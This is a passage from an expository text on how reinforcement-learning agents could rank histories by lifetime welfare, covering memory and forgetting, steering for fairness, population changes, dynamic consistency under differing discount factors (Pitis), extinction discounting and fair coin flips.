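They trained each version ten times for a million steps, with episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps. Full memory worked in episodes of up to 500 steps, but in the longest episodes it produced as much inequality as no memory. Agents that gradually forgot kept inequality low at every length. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, while protecting the worst-off person took 0.99. A million steps amount to only 100 of the longest episodes, so full memory might still work in them with more training.

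Forgetting also changes the goal. If the agent adds up the changes in welfare without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the final record. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, something that happened 50 steps earlier has about half a per cent of its original weight in that record, so an agent could neglect someone for most of the episode and make up for it at the end. Discounted rewards would give the agent a reason to treat people evenly along the way, but neither the discounted nor the undiscounted sum ranks histories by lifetime welfare.

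Siddique and colleagues leave a trained agent as it is and add a separate network that scores each action by its effect on welfare, given everyone's accumulated total. The agent then shifts towards high-scoring actions. Their welfare function is a generalised Gini function, which works like rank-discounting for a fixed number of people, except that the weights needn't fall by a constant factor.

In a simulation of two endangered species, run with 20 random seeds, the smaller population stayed larger under the steered agents than under the original agents or agents trained on the welfare function from the start. The results were weaker in a world with four crops, which again stand in for people, run with five random seeds. The table gives the returns with the PPO learning algorithm.

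| Agent | Total | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| the same agent, steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| trained on the welfare function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Steering raised the total and moved about 80 units to the two crops in the middle, but barely helped the worst-off crop. Training on the welfare function helped that crop a great deal but greatly lowered the total. With two other learning algorithms, even this training left the worst-off crop at 0.05 or less.

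### When people are added along the way

All three sets of experiments keep the number of people fixed. Kumar and Yeoh also work through an example, without learning, in which Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins her. If the allocator always favours whoever has the lower total, it gives everything to Bob until he catches up, which Kumar and Yeoh suggest could be unfair to Alice. The allocator can also misjudge lifetime welfare, because it looks only at totals so far and can't distinguish someone badly off from a young newcomer who may have a long and happy life ahead.

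Formulas that agree for a fixed population can also come apart. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues replace the geometric mean with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(w_i + \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. With a fixed number of people, this ranks outcomes almost exactly as the geometric mean does. If the number can change, it is an additive view with a critical level of $1 - \lambda$, since a life at that level adds nothing. Fan and colleagues value Nash welfare partly because changing the unit of welfare doesn't affect its ranking. That advantage disappears here, because a life at 0.5 makes the history worse, but measuring welfare in units a tenth as large turns it into a life at 5, which makes the history better.

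Births also make the rewards uneven. Suppose the ten people of world A have died with lifetime totals of 100 each, and an agent that discounts by rank with a factor of 0.9 can create an eleventh person who will live for a century at 1 per year. At birth her total is zero, so she takes the lowest position and the score falls from about 651 to 586. It then rises by one point a year to about 686, which is 35 higher than without her. If the learning algorithm also discounts rewards by 1% a year, the hundred points she adds are worth only 63.4 at her birth, less than the 65 the agent loses immediately. The agent therefore decides not to create her, although its social value function ranks the history with her higher.

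## Whether an agent's ranking can stay the same as time passes

Discounting can also make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose an agent weights the welfare of people $t$ generations away by $1/(1+t)$, and it can give ten points of welfare to one generation or fifteen to the next. Ten generations before the earlier of the two, the first option is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the second is worth 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans on the second. When the earlier generation is the present one, the options are worth 10 and 7.5, so the agent switches to the first even though nothing unexpected has happened.

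### Why consistency matters

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks best today still ranks best when the time comes to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always means to save for retirement but, whenever she could save, prefers one more small indulgence. Through her own choices, she may end up with a life very different from the one she wanted. An outsider can also exploit an inconsistent agent by charging it once to set up a plan and again to undo it.

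A constant discount factor avoids this kind of reversal. With a factor of 0.9 per generation, the comparison is always 10 against 13.5, however far away the two generations are.

Like discounting, leaving the dead out of the ranking can make an agent inconsistent over time, though it was one way to stop the average view from depending on the ancient Egyptians. Suppose ten people are alive, each with a lifetime welfare of 20, and after their deaths the agent will create either one person at 60 or ten people at 50. While the first ten are alive, they count, so the average is about 23.6 if the agent creates one person and 35 if it creates ten, and it plans to create ten. Once they have died, the averages are 60 and 50, so it creates one.

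An agent that applies one fixed ranking to whole histories, including the past, avoids this problem because it compares the same histories at every date. Human preferences often don't work this way. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Parfit, a patient wakes up in hospital unsure whether she had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a nine-hour one tomorrow. Most people would hope for the first, although it means more pain over her whole life. A ranking of whole lives favours the nine-hour operation on either day.

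### Work and play

Two goals can each be consistent and still produce an inconsistent agent when combined. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the agent discounts later play by a factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted work and play.

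| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| play forever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| work forever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| play twice, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts work, and ends up with the plan worth 1.00, the lowest of the four. (Working for one day and then playing forever would be even worse, at 0.80.)

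On the first day, the agent ranks working on the second day above playing, because playing instead would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, a net loss of 0.02. When the second day arrives, the ranking reverses, because playing now gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, a net gain of 0.2.

Predicting its later choices doesn't help the agent if those choices won't depend on what it does today. Whatever it does later, playing today adds 0.5 and working adds only 0.3. So even an agent that correctly expects to play every day will still play today, although every day it would rather work forever than play forever.

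### Why the discount factors have to match

Pitis proves that no cleverer way of combining the two goals into a single ranking that ignores the past would solve the problem in general. His theorem concerns an agent that combines several objectives, which may be different people's preferences or one person's competing aims. Each objective satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is dynamically consistent. No combined ranking meets all of these conditions:

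- Expected utility: the combined ranking also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two ways of continuing after an action the same way before the action as after it.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
- Unrestricted domain: the method of combination works for any set of objectives, including ones with different discount factors.

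He adds a technical condition that every objective makes some difference to the result.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the first and third conditions make the agent's value a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are the same in every state. Now compare two futures that could follow the same action. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences between these futures by each objective's own measure, once the action is over. Before the action, each objective discounts its difference by its own factor, so the weighted sum of the differences is $w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2$. But a dynamically consistent agent also has a discount factor of its own, $\gamma$, which it applies to the combined difference. The two calculations have to agree:

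$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

If the second objective is indifferent between two futures and the first is not, then $D_2$ is zero and the equation reduces to $\gamma_1 = \gamma$. Similarly, if only the first objective is indifferent, then $\gamma_2 = \gamma$. Such pairs are easy to construct. If the second objective ranks one future between two others, it is indifferent between the middle future and some gamble on the other two, and the first objective need not be. The discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts the unrestricted domain.

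Skalse and Abate showed that a Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum, but they assumed that the objectives share a discount factor. When the discount factors differ, a Markov reward cannot express even a weighted sum.

The theorem matters most for an agent that serves people's own preferences. Pitis mentions a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient. The theorem does not apply to an agent that adds up lifetime welfare by one standard, because that agent gives everyone the same discount factor or none. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that would apply to everybody, but leaves the question open.

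### Weights that change with history

The way out that Pitis recommends is to let the weights depend on the past. After each action, the agent updates the weight of every objective:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 in the example and both weights start at 1, the weight on work stays at 1, while the weight on play falls to 0.56 after one day and 0.31 after two. On the second day, play is worth 0.28 to the agent and work is worth 0.3, so the agent works and keeps working, carrying out the plan worth 3.20.

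In this example the agent needs only a clock, because the weights depend only on how many days have passed. But discount factors can also vary with the state and the action, and then the weights depend on what has happened. The agent can add the weights to its state, as it could with people's accumulated welfare. This takes one extra number per objective, while a full record of ten choices between work and play has 1,024 possible values.

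The updated agent is consistent because it keeps serving the preferences it had on the first day. After ten days, the weight on play is below 0.3% of its initial value, although an agent starting that day would want to play as much as this one did on the first day. If each day is a new generation, the first generation's preferences determine what all the later ones do. Giving every generation's preferences some positive weight hardly helps. Pitis points out that with infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, some finite number of early generations still decides everything.

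An alternative is to follow the best rule that applies equally on every day, which is to work forever. This rule misses an improvement that would leave nobody worse off, because playing on the first day only would give that day's decision-maker 3.20 instead of 3.00 and still give every later one 3.00.

Pitis proposes two compromises. The agent can commit itself for a fixed number of days and then reset the weights. Playing once and working for thirty days is already worth about 3.09 to the first day's decision-maker, whatever happens afterwards. The other compromise, "historical discounting", lets the influence of the past fade gradually:

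$$w_i \leftarrow \eta\, w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} + (1-\eta)\, w_i^{\text{new}}$$

Here $w_i^{\text{new}}$ is the weight that the present generation would give the objective if it were starting afresh. If $\eta$ is 1, the first generation's weights apply forever. If $\eta$ is 0, each generation uses only its own weights, and the agent procrastinates.

To test this, Pitis supposes that tastes shift over the first ten steps, from wanting to play all the time to wanting to play only now and then. He works out what the agent would do for different values of $\eta$.

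| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value to the first generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the first generation loses almost nothing, and later generations eventually get what they want. But the agent breaks the first generation's plan, so it is no longer dynamically consistent. The axioms also do not fix $\eta$, or even $\gamma$. The choice of $\gamma$ does not affect what a fully consistent agent does, because it rescales all the weights together. It does matter under historical discounting, because the agent then mixes the rescaled weights with new ones. Pitis treats the choice of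 $\gamma$ as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

### Consistency and equality

Even when everyone is equally patient, consistency can conflict with a concern for equality. The economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must rank outcomes by a sum of people's welfare if it respects everyone's lifetime welfare in the Pareto sense, is dynamically consistent, and is forward-looking, meaning that its ranking of possible futures doesn't depend on the past. Stéphane Zuber, and later Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, proved a similar result without risk, in which people must also have the same discount factor. The earlier case of sharing two units between Ann and Bob shows the conflict, because a forward-looking agent can't consider who got the first unit when it decides who gets the second.

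Hammond keeps the forward-looking condition and accepts the sum. An egalitarian has to drop that condition, but dynamic consistency then rules out very little. Any ranking of whole histories satisfies it, including one that treats the first day as special for no reason. It is natural to also require that the ranking keep its form, so that the agent later cares about recognisably the same things as it did at the start, with only the weights updated.

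Some egalitarian rankings manage this. Let $P_i$ be the welfare that person $i$ has had so far and $F_i$ the welfare still to come, and let the agent maximise

$$-\sum_i a_i\, e^{-\lambda (P_i + F_i)} = -\sum_i \big(a_i\, e^{-\lambda P_i}\big)\, e^{-\lambda F_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the person's initial weight and $\lambda$ measures aversion to inequality. The right-hand side has the same form as the original, applied to future welfare only, with a smaller weight for people who have already done well. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, Ann has had nothing and Bob has had 96, then Bob's weight is about 0.38 of Ann's, and the agent gives the next four points to her. Adding up square roots also favours Ann, but $\sqrt{P_i + F_i}$ is not a multiple of $\sqrt{F_i}$, so that agent's later rankings have a different form from its first.

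For three or more people, only these exponential rankings and plain weighted sums meet five conditions at every date. The ranking must be continuous, never prefer inequality, ignore unaffected people, respect everyone's lifetime welfare and stay the same when everyone's lifetime welfare rises by an equal amount. Much of the result depends on the last condition, which an egalitarian might reject because a ten-point gap between people at 0 and 10 may seem worse than the same gap between people at 90 and 100.

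With discounting, even the exponential ranking changes over time. If the agent discounts everyone's later welfare by 3% a period from the start, $\lambda$ also has to shrink by 3% a period. After fifty periods, $\lambda$ is about 22% of its original size, so the agent cares much less about inequality in future welfare.

### Discounting only for extinction

An agent that has to use one discount rate for everybody must still choose the rate. At 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life that begins today. Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments just because they are later "ethically indefensible". Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, start from his view and propose to discount a later life only for the chance that humanity will have died out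 before it begins.

Let $\sigma_t$ be the probability that humanity survives beyond period $t$, let $G_t$ be the people born in that period if it does, and let $u_i$ be the utility of person $i$'s life. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$W = \sum_t \sigma_t \sum_{i \in G_t} u_i$$

With a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a life that begins a century from now has a weight of about 0.90. Discounting at 2% a year would give it 0.14.

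The argument for this formula uses the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi's version of the original position, a thought experiment in which an impartial benefactor chooses between policies without knowing who in society they will turn out to be. If the population is fixed and finite, the benefactor has an equal chance of becoming each person and therefore maximises average expected utility. But if the generations could go on forever, the chances can't be equal, because they must add up to one, and infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity.

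Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore make the chances equal on the condition that a person's generation gets to exist. The probability of becoming someone in generation $t$ is then $k\sigma_t$, with the same constant $k$ for everyone. If $n_t$ people belong to generation $t$, all these probabilities must add up to 1:

$$k \sum_t \sigma_t\, n_t = 1$$

This is possible only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and the utility of a single life has an upper and a lower limit. Together, these conditions ensure that $W$ is finite.

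The expected population can be infinite even if extinction is certain in the end. If the probability of surviving to time $t$ is $1/(1+t)$, it falls to zero, but with a constant number of births each year the expected population is still infinite. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and constant births, the expected population is 1,000 times the first year's births. If births grow by 0.05% a year, it is about 2,000 times the first year's births. If they grow by 0.2% a year, births rise faster than the survival probability falls, so the expected population is infinite.

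Extinction discounting is dynamically consistent because the agent updates its probabilities as time passes. Suppose the weights $1/(1+t)$ in the opening example are survival probabilities. From ten generations away, the agent again plans to give fifteen points to the later generation. Once humanity has survived to the earlier generation, the chance of surviving one more is 11/12, so the agent compares 10 points with an expected 13.75 and keeps to its plan. The agent in the opening example switched because it restarted $t$ at zero, which gave the next generation a weight of 1/2.

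The argument also covers choices about how many people there will be. The benefactor considers a fixed list of everyone who could exist and assigns a utility of zero to those who never do. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) explain in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that a larger population then means a higher chance of coming into existence, so the benefactor maximises total rather than average welfare. If the list has 1,000 names, world A offers a 1% chance of a life at 100 and world Z offers a life at 3 for certain. Their expected values are 1 and 3, so the benefactor chooses Z.

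This step assumes much of what it is supposed to show. If the benefactor were certain to become one of the people who exist, A would offer 100 and Z would offer 3. Choosing between the two lotteries is therefore choosing between the total and the average view. Blackorby and colleagues would reject the first lottery because they hold that people who never exist have no interests for a benefactor to protect. The case for not discounting by date doesn't depend on this step, and a defender of a positive critical level could use the same survival probabilities.

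The extinction risk in the formula is also a background risk that nobody can change, such as that of a supervolcanic eruption. When policy affects the risk, the agent can't take the discount rate as given. If the number of births per year is constant, lowering the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the expected number of future births, and an agent that maximises expected total welfare would make large sacrifices to achieve that reduction.

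Graciela Chichilnisky had earlier objected that discounted sums amount to a "dictatorship of the present". If a discounted sum ranks one history above another, no change confined to sufficiently distant generations can reverse that ranking. This is also true of extinction discounting. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and constant births, everyone born more than 10,000 years from now has less than 0.005% of the total weight. Chichilnisky proposed adding a second term for welfare in the infinitely distant future. She and her colleagues suggest interpreting the weight on that term as the probability that humanity never dies out. On that interpretation, an agent that is certain of eventual extinction has no reason to include the term. The objection is also much weaker against discounting for extinction risk than against discounting for impatience, because extinction discounting gives distant people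 little weight only to the extent that they are unlikely to exist.

### The parent who refuses to flip again

So far, history has mattered because of how well people's lives have gone. The chances they had may also matter. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to either. She flips, and Benjamin loses. He reminds her that she prefers a flip to giving the treat to Abigail, and asks her to flip again. She refuses, saying that he has already had his chance.

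Her preference conflicts with the independence axiom, as in Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. Her refusal also depends on the past, because she has the same options after the flip as before it but now prefers to give Abigail the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend such preferences in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They suggest that a 50% chance of getting a good can be worth more than half as much as the good, which makes it worthwhile to spread the chances equally. They also explain why the mother shouldn't flip again. If she flips once more if Benjamin loses, his chance is three-quarters and Abigail's is one-quarter, which removes the fairness the first flip was meant to provide.

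In a harder case, the agent can give a good to Cara or flip a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it, though the winner would benefit slightly less than Cara would. The agent prefers to flip because that spreads the chances more equally. But once the coin has landed, the agent seems to have reason to give the good to Cara after all, since she would benefit more. An agent that foresees this would not bother to flip, and so could never use a coin to treat people fairly. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people often use coins successfully. They argue that the flip gives Ann and Bob a benefit that lasts even for the loser, and that ignoring the result would take it away. The agent can therefore predict that it will give the good to the winner.

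One can reconcile all this with expected utility by including the fairness of the flip in the description of the outcome. "Abigail gets the treat after one fair flip" is then a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat without one". Suppose the mother assigns utility 1 to either child getting the treat after one fair flip, and 0.8 to either child getting it any other way. Before the flip, flipping is worth 1 and handing over the treat without flipping is worth 0.8. After Benjamin has lost, giving Abigail the treat is worth 1 and flipping again is worth 0.8. The mother maximises expected utility throughout and never changes her plan.

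Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that, under this reply, the agent formally satisfies the principle of looking only at future consequences, though perhaps not in spirit, because part of the "future" consequence is a fact about the past. If any difference in how an outcome came about can make it a different outcome, no pattern of choices violates the independence axiom. Stewart had the same worry about treating a world as a new option whenever the menu changes. Keeping the axiom useful requires a separate argument about which differences matter, and expected-utility theory doesn't supply it.

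Redescription also disrupts how the theory measures utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof requires the agent to rank gambles that give an outcome at every probability. If the outcome is "Abigail gets the treat by a fair flip", one of these gambles makes it certain, but a flip she is certain to win isn't fair. Changing the probabilities therefore changes the outcomes whose utility the agent is trying to measure.

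For an agent that ranks histories by lifetime welfare, the simplest solution is to count a fair chance as part of how well a person's life goes. Suppose a prize is worth 10, and a fair chance at it is worth 1 to each of two people, win or lose. Flipping a coin for the prize gives a total of 12, while giving it to one of them without a flip gives 10, so the flip is better even on the total view. This solution doesn't extend to a flip that decides which of two possible people will be born, because the one who loses never has a life that the chance could improve.
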